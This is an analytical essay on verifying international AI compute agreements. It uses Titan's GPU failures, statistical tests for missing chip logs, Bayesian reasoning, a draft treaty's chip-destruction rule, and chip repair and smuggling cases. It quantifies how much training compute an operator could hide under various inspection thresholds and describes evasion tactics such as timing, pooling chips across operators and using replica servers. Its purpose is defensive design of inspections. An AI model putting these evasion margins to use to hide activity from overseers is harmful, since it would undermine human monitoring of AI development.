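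Suppose Titan's GPUs had kept usage logs on the chip, and in early 2015 an inspector had set the baseline at the observed rate of one failure a week. The inspector would have expected about 13 missing logs a quarter. If GPUs failed independently, 30 or more logs would go missing by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 quarters. At the peak, Titan lost at least 30 nodes in three days.

The comparison is rough because the early figure may count only failures that stopped jobs, while the later one counts nodes taken out of service. But the rate rose about eighty-fold, far too much for this difference to explain. Oak Ridge would also have looked suspicious if judged against the projected rate of one failure a day, because its losses at the peak were twelve times that.

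The test would have been wrong because it assumed that GPUs fail independently. Titan's older GPUs had the same weak resistors, most were about the same age, and they were exposed to the same air. When one resistor corroded through, many others were close to failing. A fair test therefore has to allow for clustered failures, but some clusters will be too large for any reasonable allowance. In those cases, the inspector has to find out what happened to the chips.

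### What made the innocent explanation credible

Nobody suspected Oak Ridge of hiding anything, but the laboratory had evidence that would have helped it defend itself if someone had.

The failed boards were the best evidence, because an inspector could have picked dead boards at random and checked a particular resistor for silver sulfide. An operator that had destroyed its GPUs with a hammer or a power surge would have had trouble faking such specific damage thousands of times.

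NVIDIA's involvement is also evidence that the defect was real, since a supplier has little reason to admit to a defect that doesn't exist. The accuracy of NVIDIA's predictions supports this too, but it doesn't show that every GPU reported dead had failed. Unless it had to hand over the dead boards for inspection, an operator with access to the predictions could use them to choose which healthy GPUs to report as dead, and its losses would still match the expected pattern.

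According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *SMC 2021 Data Challenge*, the lab also recorded each GPU's serial number and location, and a repaired GPU might go back into a different place. An inspector could have used these records to spot a "dead" GPU that later reappeared.

Outside scientists also noticed the failures. Wang and colleagues found that users ran smaller jobs to avoid bad GPUs, or reserved a spare node or two in case one failed. Among jobs that used 10,000 nodes or more, the share using GPUs fell from 58.5% in 2015 to 41.6% in 2016. These users didn't work for the operator and had their own records, whereas a company training a secret model would have no such outside witnesses.

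All of this evidence comes from one machine, though. If the resistor was at fault, the same boards should also have failed at other sites, at least those with similar heat and air. Comparing failures across sites would be a valuable check for AI chips, because many companies run the same chip models and one operator can't fake failures in another's building. Operators or the chipmaker would have to share their failure data with the inspector, which they rarely do now.

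Physical evidence also doesn't last. When Titan shut down, Oak Ridge planned to recycle its components, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), so an inspector who arrived a year later would probably have found only the data.

### How far Titan resembles a modern AI cluster

The K20X is several generations older than the H100. It had 6 GB of ordinary graphics memory on the board, while an H100 has 80 GB or more of high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor. Titan had one GPU per node and used air cooling. AI servers usually have eight GPUs, and many of the newest racks use liquid cooling, which should weaken the effect of height in the cabinet. Titan's workload also varied much more than a training run that keeps thousands of chips busy for months.

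People still use Titan to argue about how long AI chips will last. The blogger Goedecke cites its survival curves as some of the little hard data available. The curves are a poor guide to the lifetime of an H100, because they mostly reflect failures of one kind of resistor.

Titan's GPU failures are a better guide to how today's AI chips might fail than to how often. An accelerator still depends on many small, cheap parts besides its processor, and if a company buys 100,000 accelerators at once, all of them may contain a part from the same bad batch. The failures could then come years later, after the chipmaker has stopped making replacements and before anyone knows the cause.

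## A worked example with 100,000 chips: when are too many logs missing?

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 accelerators and 4% of them fail permanently each year. The rate is invented, though it lies between the 0.8% and 9% that figures from real clusters would support. An inspector visits every 90 days, and in that time the operator should lose

100,000 × 0.04 × 90/365 ≈ 986 chips

which is close enough to 1,000 to use the round number. Suppose also that each chip keeps its log in its own memory and that, to begin with, nobody can read the log of a dead chip. The baseline is then 1,000 missing logs per visit.

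### If the inspector knows the failure rate

If chips fail independently and at a known average rate, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is μ, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The upper-tail test adds up these probabilities for the count the inspector found and every higher count. The sum, called the p-value, is the chance that an honest operator would lose at least that many logs. The inspector chooses a false-alarm level in advance, say 1%, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below that level.

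With an average of 1,000 missing logs, the alarm sounds when more than 1,074 are missing. Approximating the count with a bell curve gives the same threshold. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, here 31.6, and the top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the average. That puts the threshold at 1,000 + 2.33 × 31.6, or about 1,074.

(Strictly, the Poisson formula is itself an approximation, because a chip can die only once. When just 1% of the chips die, this makes almost no difference. Rounding 986 up to 1,000 matters more, since it raises the threshold by about 14.)

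A test also needs power, which is the probability of catching an operator who is withholding logs. If the operator withholds 75 logs on top of its honest losses, the inspector has about an even chance of noticing. The chance rises to 80% at about 100 withheld logs, or one for every thousand chips, so on these assumptions the test is very sensitive.

### If the failure rate is uncertain

No inspector would know the rate that well. Suppose 4% is only the best estimate, and the true rate for this operator's chips could easily be 30% higher or lower (a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points). Even this is a generous assumption about what the inspector knows, given that Arfeen and colleagues cite a sevenfold variation within one cluster.

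The usual way to handle this is to imagine two steps. First, nature draws the fleet's true failure rate from a spread of possible rates. Then the chips fail at random at that rate. If the spread has a shape called the gamma distribution, the resulting count follows a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

μ + (c × μ)²

where c is the uncertainty in the rate, here 0.3. The first term is the ordinary Poisson scatter and equals 1,000. The second is (300)², or 90,000. So nearly all of the variation now comes from not knowing the rate, and the standard deviation rises from 32 to about 302.

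The bell-curve shortcut would put the new threshold at 1,000 + 2.33 × 302, or about 1,700. That is too low, because the negative binomial has a longer upper tail than a bell curve. At 1,700, the false-alarm rate would be about 2%, twice what the inspector intended. The correct 1% threshold is about 1,830. If the uncertainty were 50% instead of 30%, the threshold would be about 2,500.

An inspector who ignored the uncertainty in the failure rate and kept the threshold of 1,074 would flag about 37% of honest operators, averaged over the possible failure rates, rather than the intended 1%.

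A bigger fleet doesn't fix this. With a million chips, the baseline is 10,000. If the failure rate is known, the threshold is about 10,233, only 2.3% above the baseline. With 30% uncertainty in the rate, it is about 18,300, still 83% above the baseline. More chips average out the luck of individual failures but don't reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate.

A Dutch murder case shows how much this can matter. In 2003 a court convicted Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, after a statistician testified that the chance of so many deaths and emergencies happening on her shifts was 1 in 342 million. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) reanalyzed the same data in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*. She had been on duty for 14 of 27 incidents, compared with about three expected from her share of the shifts. The probability of 14 or more is 1 in 3.8 million if every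 nurse has the same underlying rate of incidents, but 1 in 49 if the rates differ between nurses.

Gill and colleagues understate the variation they assumed by calling it "modest". In their model, the standard deviation of the rates is as large as the average, over three times the 30% in the chip example. But the point still holds if the rates vary less. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

The figure of 1 in 342 million was also wrong because the statistician calculated a p-value for each of three wards and multiplied them. An inspector with several sites to check could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an operator has three data centres, each with an unremarkable p-value of 0.2. The product is 0.008. Three honest sites would give a product that low about 14% of the time, so it is much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.008 would be. Multiplying also makes an operator look guiltier the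 more sites it has. Adding up the missing logs from all the sites and testing the total avoids the problem.

### If inspectors can read most of the dead chips

Now suppose a laboratory can recover the log from nine in ten dead chips. The expected number of missing logs falls to 100. If the failure rate is known, the alarm threshold is 124 missing logs. If the failure rate is uncertain by 30%, the threshold rises to 174 using the bell-curve approximation, or about 187 using the more accurate negative binomial distribution.

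Reading dead chips therefore cuts the largest shortfall that escapes the alarm (the slack) from about 830 logs to 87, even though the inspector knows no more about failure rates. That is nearly as good as knowing the failure rate perfectly and reading no dead chips, which would give a slack of about 75. Reading the chips looks like the better option, because inspectors could examine dead chips themselves but depend on operators for most of the data on failure rates.

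However, this depends on the "nine in ten" figure being right. If the laboratory could read only eight in ten, an honest operator would have about 200 unreadable chips, which is above both thresholds. The inspector would need to measure the recovery rate on chips that nobody has a motive to destroy.

### How much training the slack could hide

At the H100 speed Shavit uses, one chip-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so a chip running for all 90 days performs about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Multiplying that by the slack gives how much computing an operator could hide in one visit period.

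| Case | Baseline | Alarm above | Slack (chips) | Hidden computing, FLOP | Hidden logs needed for 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate, no dead chip readable | 1,000 | 1,074 | 75 | 6 × 10^23 | 100 |
| Rate uncertain by 30%, no dead chip readable | 1,000 | 1,830 | 830 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1,090 |
| Known rate, nine in ten readable | 100 | 124 | 24 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 33 |
| Rate uncertain by 30%, nine in ten readable | 100 | 187 | 87 | 7 × 10^23 | 115 |

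The first row is about the training compute of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model, which Shavit puts at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The second is about two and a half times that of Google's 2022 model PaLM. With the bell-curve threshold of 1,700, the slack would be 700 chips and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the largest of these figures, 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, is only about 5% of what the projected Chinchilla-1T would need. A very crude test could therefore be enough for a rule aimed at runs of 10^26 FLOP, but not for one aimed at 10^24.

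The figures in the table assume that every hidden chip runs at its peak speed and that the chips share the work perfectly. Real training runs fall well short of that. Pattabiraman and colleagues cite an average GPU utilisation of 32–36% for the training of GPT-4, which would cut the figures to about a third. Faster chips would raise the figures again.

The slack can also be larger than the table suggests, because the table measures it from the inspector's baseline rather than the operator's actual losses. The more reliable an operator's chips are, the more logs it can withhold. If it knows that only 700 chips will die, it can withhold another 1,130 logs, representing nearly 9 × 10^24 FLOP, before the number missing reaches 1,830.

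An operator hiding a run has to lose the log of every chip that could reveal it. Genuine failures don't help much, because they hit chips at random and leave most of the run's chips working. The 75 or 830 chips would have to be the ones that could reveal the run, so it is worth checking which logs are missing as well as how many.

### Which chips, when, and how hard they were working

Large training runs need chips with fast connections to each other. If an operator destroyed the chips from a secret run, many of them would probably come from the same part of the network.

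If the fleet consists of about 98 connected groups of 1,024 chips, then in the case where inspectors can read most dead chips, the baseline of 100 missing logs works out to about one per group. The chance that a particular group is missing eight or more is about 1 in 80,000, and the chance that at least one of the 98 groups is missing that many is about 1 in 800. That is well under 1%, so an inspector who finds such a group should ask questions even if the fleet's total is an ordinary 100.

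This works only if most dead chips are readable. If none are, each group should have about ten missing logs, and eight would be slightly fewer than normal. The alarm for a single group would then go off at 25 missing logs.

A single failed server with eight GPUs would account for eight missing logs in one group. The Poisson calculation treats the eight losses as independent, even though one failure could have caused them all. An inspector should therefore count failed servers, or failure events, before counting chips. Even then, some servers fail much more often than others. Pattabiraman and colleagues report that a small proportion of servers causes most of the repeat failures, and that nobody can identify them in advance. Servers in a group might also share a cooling loop or come from the same bad batch.

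Timing is another pattern to check. An operator hiding a run would prefer to use its chips for as long as possible and claim they failed just before the inspector arrived, whereas real failures should be spread over the whole 90 days. But people tend to underestimate how uneven random events are. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society on suspected murders by doctors and nurses, gives the example of 1,000 events scattered at random over a year. The chance of eight or more events on any particular date is under 1%, but the chance that at least one date has eight or more is over 93%.

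With 1,000 chip failures in 90 days, the average is about 11 a day. The chance of 20 or more failures on any given day is about 1%, but the chance of at least one such day in the quarter is about 60%. So one such day is weak evidence of concealment unless the inspector had a reason to look at that day before seeing the data.

Larger bursts of reported failures can also have innocent causes. Staff who count their stock before an inspection will find spares that failed weeks earlier and report them all at once. Power problems affect many machines at once. Cui and colleagues list eight system-wide outages on the Delta supercomputer in two and a half years, one of them from power fluctuations during a tornado. GPU errors caused none of them, and the list doesn't include whether any of the outages damaged GPUs.

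Knowing when a cluster of failures began can help an honest operator, because everyone can then look for what changed at that time. Green and colleagues describe a neonatal ward in England where a rise in deaths aroused suspicion. A statistician worked out when the rise began, and a neonatologist recognised that date as when the ward changed its milk formula supplier. An operator might similarly find that its failures began with a new power supply or a firmware update.

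The inspector could also ask what the failed chips were doing before they failed. Baker and colleagues suggest that sensors outside the chips could record how much power they draw. Suppose 60% of the fleet was running at full power. If 80 of the 100 chips with unreadable logs had been at full power, that would be about four standard deviations above the expected 60.

But running at full power may have caused the chips to fail. If chips at full power fail at twice the rate of the others, the inspector should expect 75 of the 100 to have been at full power, so 80 would not be unusual. How much faster accelerators fail under full load isn't well established, so it is hard to say how many to expect.

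There is a close parallel in the nursing cases. Green and colleagues discuss a hospital where more patients die in the morning, when more nurses are on duty, so most full-time nurses see more deaths at work than happen while they are away. In a made-up example, the evidence against a nurse has a p-value of 0.017, which many scientists would call significant. The p-value rises to 0.378 once the analysis accounts for the time of day.

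A stronger version of the power test is to look for contradictions between the operator's reports and the sensor readings, instead of comparing averages. If an operator reports that a chip died on day 10 and the sensor shows it drawing full power on day 40, a high failure rate under load can't explain that. The remaining innocent explanations are a clerical mistake or a sensor that was measuring a neighbouring chip.

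The inspector should choose all of these tests before seeing the data, because almost any set of 1,000 failures will look odd in some way. Even three independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, have a combined rate of about 3%. The technician who decides whether a log is unreadable also shouldn't know which chips are under suspicion. Green and colleagues work through a case in which investigators classify 15% of deaths as suspicious when they think a killer was present and 5% when they don't. Deaths had doubled for other reasons, and the biased classification turned that into a sixfold rise in suspicious deaths, with a p-value of 0.0068, although the nurse in the example was innocent.

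### Losses too small to notice in one visit

A patient operator could stay below the alarm at every visit. If the inspector knows the failure rate and the operator withholds 40 logs per visit, each visit has only about a 14% chance of setting off the alarm. But 40 chips running for 90 days could do about as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, and after two years the total would be close to what it took to train PaLM.

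The simplest remedy is to add up the missing logs from all the visits. Over eight visits, the baseline is 8,000 missing logs with a standard deviation of about 89, so an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would sound above roughly 8,208. The operator's 320 hidden logs would bring the expected count to 8,320, and the chance of detection rises to about 89%.

Waiting two years to do one test is slow, though, and testing the running total at 1% after each visit would produce more false alarms than 1%. Sequential tests solve this by keeping a score. After each visit, the inspector adds

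N × ln(R) − (R − 1) × μ

where N is the number of missing logs, μ is the baseline and R is the increase that the inspector wants to detect. The formula is the logarithm of how much likelier the count would be if losses were R times the baseline than if they were normal. For an increase of 4%, R is 1.04. An honest visit with 1,000 missing logs lowers the score by about 0.78, and a visit with 1,040 raises it by about 0.79.

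In a sequential probability ratio test, the inspector raises the alarm if the score reaches an upper limit and clears the operator if it falls to a lower one. For a 1% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, the limits are approximately ln(0.8/0.01), or 4.4, and ln(0.2/0.99), or −1.6. A score that rises by 0.79 per visit passes 4.4 at the sixth visit, after about a year and a half.

A related method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, never lets the score go below zero. *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgeons' results, explains that without this floor, a long run of good results would build up credit that could hide a later deterioration. An operator could exploit that credit by behaving well for five years and then cheating. The drawback of the floor is that even an honest operator will set off the alarm if the inspector watches for long enough, so designers usually state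 the average time between false alarms instead of a single false-alarm rate. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* attributes the method's popularity partly to its ability to detect small, persistent changes.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system using risk adjusted sequential probability* applied one of these tests to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. The test was set to detect a doubling of the expected odds of death, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% rate of missed cases. It flagged six of 83 yearly hospital results, at three hospitals, while the state's reports had flagged five, at two hospitals. The agreement is reasonable, but a doubling is far easier to detect than an increase of 4%.

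No sequential test can find a 4% increase if the inspector doesn't know the baseline failure rate to within 4%. The inspector could learn it from the operator's own history, since after four honest visits and about 4,000 failures, chance alone would leave the rate uncertain by only about 1.6%. Later changes would then stand out, although some would come from chips aging. But if an operator cheats from the first visit, its hidden losses become part of the baseline, so the inspector would see no change.

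### Many operators, and very small ones

An inspector would watch more than one operator. If 50 honest operators each face a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round of visits is about 39%. With four rounds a year, the inspector should expect about two false alarms a year.

The standard correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the false-alarm level by the number of tests, so each operator would face a level of 0.02%. If the failure rate is known, the alarm threshold rises only slightly, from 1,074 to about 1,114. With 30% uncertainty in that rate, it rises from 1,830 to about 2,400, and the slack grows by about 70%. *Statistical Methods for Healthcare Regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) addresses the same problem for regulators who monitor many data series at many hospitals.

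The court's statistician in the de Berk case corrected for this at her first hospital by multiplying his p-value by 27, the number of nurses who worked on the ward. At the second hospital he made no correction, because she was already the suspect. That reasoning holds if the first result was sound. For chips, it means that an inspector who picks one operator out of 50 because of its missing logs can't treat those same logs as a fresh test of that operator, but could use the logs from the next visit.

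Small fleets have the opposite problem. An operator with 1,000 chips should lose about 10 in a visit period, and the 1% alarm goes off at 19. An operator with 100 chips should lose one, and the alarm goes off at five. If the smaller operator hid two chips, the inspector would have about an 8% chance of noticing. A different statistic wouldn't help, because there are too few failures to compare. Green and colleagues show that even among 800 patients, a rise in bad outcomes from 5 in 400 to 10 in 400 isn't statistically significant.

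A fleet that small hardly matters on its own, because two chips could do only about 5% of the work of training GPT-3 in 90 days. But Shavit warns that several operators could each contribute a few chips to a shared training run, perhaps because their government made them, and suggests that an international inspector treat them all as one large operator. If 1,000 operators each hid two of their 100 chips, each would probably escape its own test, but the pooled count would be 3,000 against a baseline of 1,000, enough to set off even the alarm at 1,830. The operators would also have to train a model across 1,000 sites, over connections far slower than those inside a data centre.

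### From an alarm to the probability of concealment

A 1% false-alarm rate means that an honest operator has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm. The inspector wants to know how likely it is that an operator who triggered an alarm is honest. That probability can be very different from 1%, because it also depends on how common cheating is. Concluding from an alarm that the operator is 99% likely to be guilty confuses the two probabilities, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

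Bayes' rule connects them. Suppose that 1% of operators are hiding something (the prior), that the test catches 80% of those, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 operators:

- 100 are concealing, and 80 of them set off the alarm.
- 9,900 are honest, and 99 of them set off the alarm.

Of the 179 alarms, 80 are real, so an alarm means about a 45% chance of concealment. An alarm multiplies the odds of concealment by 80% / 1%, or 80, from 1:99 to 80:99.

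The answer depends heavily on the prior. If one operator in 1,000 is cheating, the chance that an alarm means cheating is about 7%, and if one in ten is, it is about 90%. Nobody has data on how often operators would cheat on a rule that doesn't exist yet, and two governments that distrust each other would probably start from very different priors. They could then agree on every number in the inspector's report and still disagree about how likely cheating was. The size of the excess also matters. Counts of 1,080 and 3,000 would both set off the alarm at 1,074, but 3,000 is much stronger evidence that something unusual happened.

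The calculation so far allows only for concealment and chance, but a bad batch of chips can also set off the alarm. The Titan supercomputer's failures, for example, came from a defect shared by thousands of boards. Suppose that 2% of honest operators have a bad batch in a given period, and that a bad batch always sets off the alarm. Of the 9,900 honest operators, 198 now set it off because of a bad batch and another 97 by chance. Only 80 of the 375 alarms come from concealment, so the chance that an alarm indicates concealment falls from 45% to about 21%.

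The inspector can improve this estimate by examining the dead boards. If the examination is reliable and finds no common defect, it rules out bad batches, and the chance of concealment returns to about 45%. To learn more, the inspector needs a different kind of evidence, such as power readings from chips that the operator had reported dead. If such readings were ten times as likely under concealment as under honest error, they would raise the chance to about 89%.

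## Broken chips in a draft treaty: registers, returns and certified destruction

The worked example mostly relied on the operator's report of which chips were dead. A treaty could instead require every chip to stay registered until inspectors have certified its destruction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include this rule in a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI that would outperform people at every mental task. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

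### How many untracked chips matter

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site. The Strict Threshold is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took three times that much computation.

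States would have to move every "covered chip cluster", meaning one with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. The draft accepts that a small group of unmonitored chips could easily cross the lower threshold, but a cheater would have to run them for much longer to cross the upper one.

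Those times imply about the same computing per chip-day as in the worked example, so the number of H100s that could finish a 10^24 run in 90 days is

10^24 / (8.6 × 10^19 × 90) ≈ 130

The operator in the worked example lost about 1,000 of its 100,000 chips in 90 days. If 130 of those "dead" chips were running in another building, they could complete a forbidden run before the next inspection.

The number could also fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that pace, about 43 chips could do next year what takes 130 now, and about 14 the year after. The draft restricts AI research partly for this reason.

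### Article V and its seventh paragraph

Article V gives each state 120 days to submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, and their serial numbers "where available". The state must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it must also give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move.

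Under Paragraph 7, a broken, defective or surplus chip still counts as a working one until the technical body has arranged for someone to certify its destruction. States may not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody may salvage or sell the parts without permission. Scher and colleagues leave the approved methods of destruction to an annex they haven't written.

The rule removes an easy way to hide a chip. Under Shavit's sampling scheme, an operator could put a chip beyond inspection just by reporting it destroyed. Paragraph 7 requires an operator who reports a chip destroyed to show the inspector either the board or a destruction certificate. In effect, every registered chip is presumed to work unless the operator produces a certificate.

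Treaties have used supervised destruction before. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

But paragraph 7 only establishes where a chip is, and an inspector also needs to know what the chip did. An operator could run a secret job on a registered chip, smash it and hand over the remains, and would still comply with the rule as long as nobody could prove the damage was deliberate. The paragraph also doesn't require anyone to read a chip's log before the chip is destroyed. Unless the annex adds that requirement, an inspector could end up supervising the destruction of the only evidence.

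The draft also has no procedure for a chip that the operator can't present because a thief took it or a contractor shredded it by mistake. Nobody can certify the destruction of a missing chip, so under the draft it would count as working forever. The draft's general process for settling disputes might have to deal with these cases one at a time.

### What the rule costs an honest operator

The biggest drawback is probably delay. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with a 4% annual failure rate, about 11 chips fail every day. If each has to wait 14 days before it can leave for repair, about 150 are waiting at any time. A replacement from outside is also a transfer, so it needs 14 days' notice too. NVIDIA (2023) promises in its support terms to ship a replacement by the next business day after it approves a return. If every failed GPU kept a whole eight-GPU server out of use while the operator waited,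 about 1,200 chips would be idle, or 1.2% of the fleet.

Operators could avoid most of this by keeping spares on site, which NVIDIA already sells as a service. They could also agree on a fixed schedule, such as one truck every Monday, give two weeks' notice of each shipment, and add the serial numbers on the day. The inspector wouldn't know which chips were leaving until then. The draft's exception for emergency transfers wouldn't help, because it covers only safety and security.

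The draft treaty would be harder on repair firms. It counts broken chips as working ones, so on a literal reading, a workshop with 17 broken H100s would contain a covered chip cluster. The workshop would have to become a declared facility and accept monitoring.

Guarding dead chips should take fairly little labour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as possible now but labour-intensive. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to run, so chips stacked on a table plainly aren't in use. An operator could keep each quarter's dead boards in a locked room with a camera, and inspectors could certify them all in one visit.

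### One failed chip, from diagnosis to scrap

Most of the paperwork for tracking a dead chip already exists, because companies need it for warranties, shipping and accounts.

| Step | Document | Who writes it | What an inspector could compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Test report with an error code | Operator, using the chipmaker's software | A repeat of the test, or the chipmaker's support record |
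| Removal | Maintenance ticket and inventory entry | Operator | Power readings from that server |
| Return | Return number and waybill | Chipmaker or server maker, and the carrier | The depot's receiving log |
| Repair | Work order and test result | Repairer | Orders for parts, and later registers |
| Replacement | Shipping record with the new serial number | Chipmaker or server maker | The operator's register |
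| Resale | Invoice, and an export filing if the chip goes abroad | Seller | The buyer's register and customs records |
| Shredding | Destruction certificate | Operator or shredding firm | The inspector's own count of the boards |

The operator controls the first two steps. In *Questions*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, the owner of a small desktop machine reports that it failed the "Power Stress" part of NVIDIA's diagnostic test and gives the error code. A data centre would run similar tests itself, so an inspector who doubted a result would need the board to repeat the test.

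*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a better removal rate than any in the earlier comparison of clusters. In a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 110 in 90 days instead of the 1,000 in the worked example. But 0.45% of 1,056 is only about five GPUs a year, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

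Returns leave the best evidence because several companies record the same event. In its H100 server manual, NVIDIA tells customers to get a return number for every part they send back and to install only replacements from NVIDIA. An operator would need false records from both the carrier and the depot to fake a return. Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing similar documents, including waybills and warehouse receiving reports, to check that exported chips reached the right buyer.

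Some customers never send the part back, though. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020) describes a service that lets them keep defective components that may still hold sensitive data. Dell sells a similar service for GPUs and continues support only on the replacement. An operator could report a working GPU as failed, keep it under one of these services and receive a new one. It would then have two working GPUs, while the manufacturer's records would show one failure and one replacement. Paragraph 7 would catch this because the old GPU would stay on the register alongside the new one.

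Dell's service doesn't apply when Dell decides to replace parts as a precaution. More than half of the GPUs that Oak Ridge replaced in Titan apparently still worked, and under terms like Dell's the manufacturer could have taken all of them back. So after a mass recall, an inspector might have to look for the evidence in the manufacturer's warehouse.

### Dead chips that come back

A chip that has been replaced may go back into use. The warranty for one of NVIDIA's desktop machines allows the company to use refurbished parts, so a part that one customer returns may end up with another. If manufacturers do the same with data-centre GPUs, a register would have to allow for a chip that one operator returns as broken and another later receives in working order, and link its old and new serial numbers.

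BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that about a dozen small firms in China repair NVIDIA AI chips outside the manufacturer's system. The United States bans the export of H100s to China, so NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace them there. One firm in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800), and tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers. Another can repair up to 200 a month.

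These firms fix circuit boards and memory and replace broken parts without a return number from NVIDIA. At its top speed, the larger firm could repair 130 chips in about eight days, and that many chips could complete a forbidden run in 90 days. An operator can therefore honestly report a chip as dead because repairing it isn't worth the money, and somebody else can then repair it. The ban on salvage is probably aimed at the same problem, since dead boards are an obvious source of spare parts for other boards.

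Resale makes chips harder to follow. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server makers generally aren't liable under US export rules for what happens after a distributor resells a chip, unless they knew the buyer would divert it. There are only a few big distributors but many small resellers in many countries. US rules still bind foreign resellers, but American inspectors may have no practical way to see their records. Under the draft treaty, the reseller's own government would have to report the sale.

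### Customers want storage wiped, and inspectors want to read it

Most owners who shred old hardware do so to destroy the data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the latest revision of the US standard for this, SP 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort.

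BitRaser's *What is a Certificate of Destruction?* lists the minimum contents of the certificate filled in after the work is done. They include the serial number, the method, the tool, how the result was checked, and the names and signatures of those who checked it. None of these has to come from an outside witness, so the certificate is useful to a customer who trusts the operator and wants proof of careful work, but much less useful to an inspector who suspects the operator.

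The conflict is probably sharpest over disks. An inspector can't interpret a chip's hashes without the weights and training records on the operator's disks, but a cloud customer may want those disks shredded when they fail. Paragraph 7 covers only AI chips, so the operator could shred the disks without violating it.

Customers and inspectors both want the dead part to stay in the building. Customers pay for media retention to keep their data away from repair depots, and the inspector would prefer to find the part in a locked room at the data centre. They disagree only about what happens next, and the order of work could settle much of that conflict. The inspector would read the chip's log, which in Shavit's scheme contains hashes and no customer data, and then watch the operator shred the chip.

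Disks need a different arrangement because they hold the secrets themselves. If a disk still works, the operator can copy its weights and training records to another disk before wiping it. If a disk was encrypted before it failed, the operator could keep it and leave the key with the inspector, so that neither could read the disk alone. Once the inspection was over, they could destroy the key instead of the data, a method the NIST standard calls cryptographic erase. This arrangement works only if a laboratory could still recover the disk's contents.

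### Proving which chip a dead board was

An inspector who watches a board being shredded also has to know which chip is on it. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the scheme included filling a facility with non-working replica servers, labelled with serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

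Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and look for tampering on the labels. Ideally, they would also have each chip prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key. These checks are much less useful for dead chips, because a replica that doesn't work is suspicious in a running server but looks normal in a box of failed chips.

Chips also have an identifier that doesn't depend on running software. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya explains that factories can burn an electronic ID into each die, the piece of silicon inside a chip. The ID usually records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it with a standard adapter through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip.

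The factory writes a chip's ID by blowing tiny fuses, which nobody can restore. A forger could corrupt the number by blowing more of them, but changing it to a chosen value would require opening the package and rebuilding circuits with an ion beam, which would leave traces that a laboratory could find.

A chip that can't run a program may still have a working test circuit, so this method should identify some dead chips, though probably not badly burnt ones. Unlike the secret key, the ID could be faked by a replica with a cheap circuit that returns the right number, so the inspector would also need to look at the die.

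Nobody has a good method for identifying a damaged chip once its secret keys no longer work. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, covers the related problem of taking chips apart to look for hidden circuits. The participants asked how to link a half-destroyed chip to its identity and didn't find a protocol, though one suggestion was to put a physical watermark in the hardware. They also noted that nobody can repeat a test that destroys its sample, so other parties have to trust whoever ran it. For a treaty between rivals, that is a good reason to have American and Chinese inspectors watch each destruction together.

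The identity check can also come before anyone destroys the board. Avellar and Grunewald propose that US officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. A late chip would trigger an investigation. This would work well for dead boards, since sending them in takes no server offline. The draft treaty would need an exception for such requests, because its notice period is 14 days.

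### Records that start at the factory

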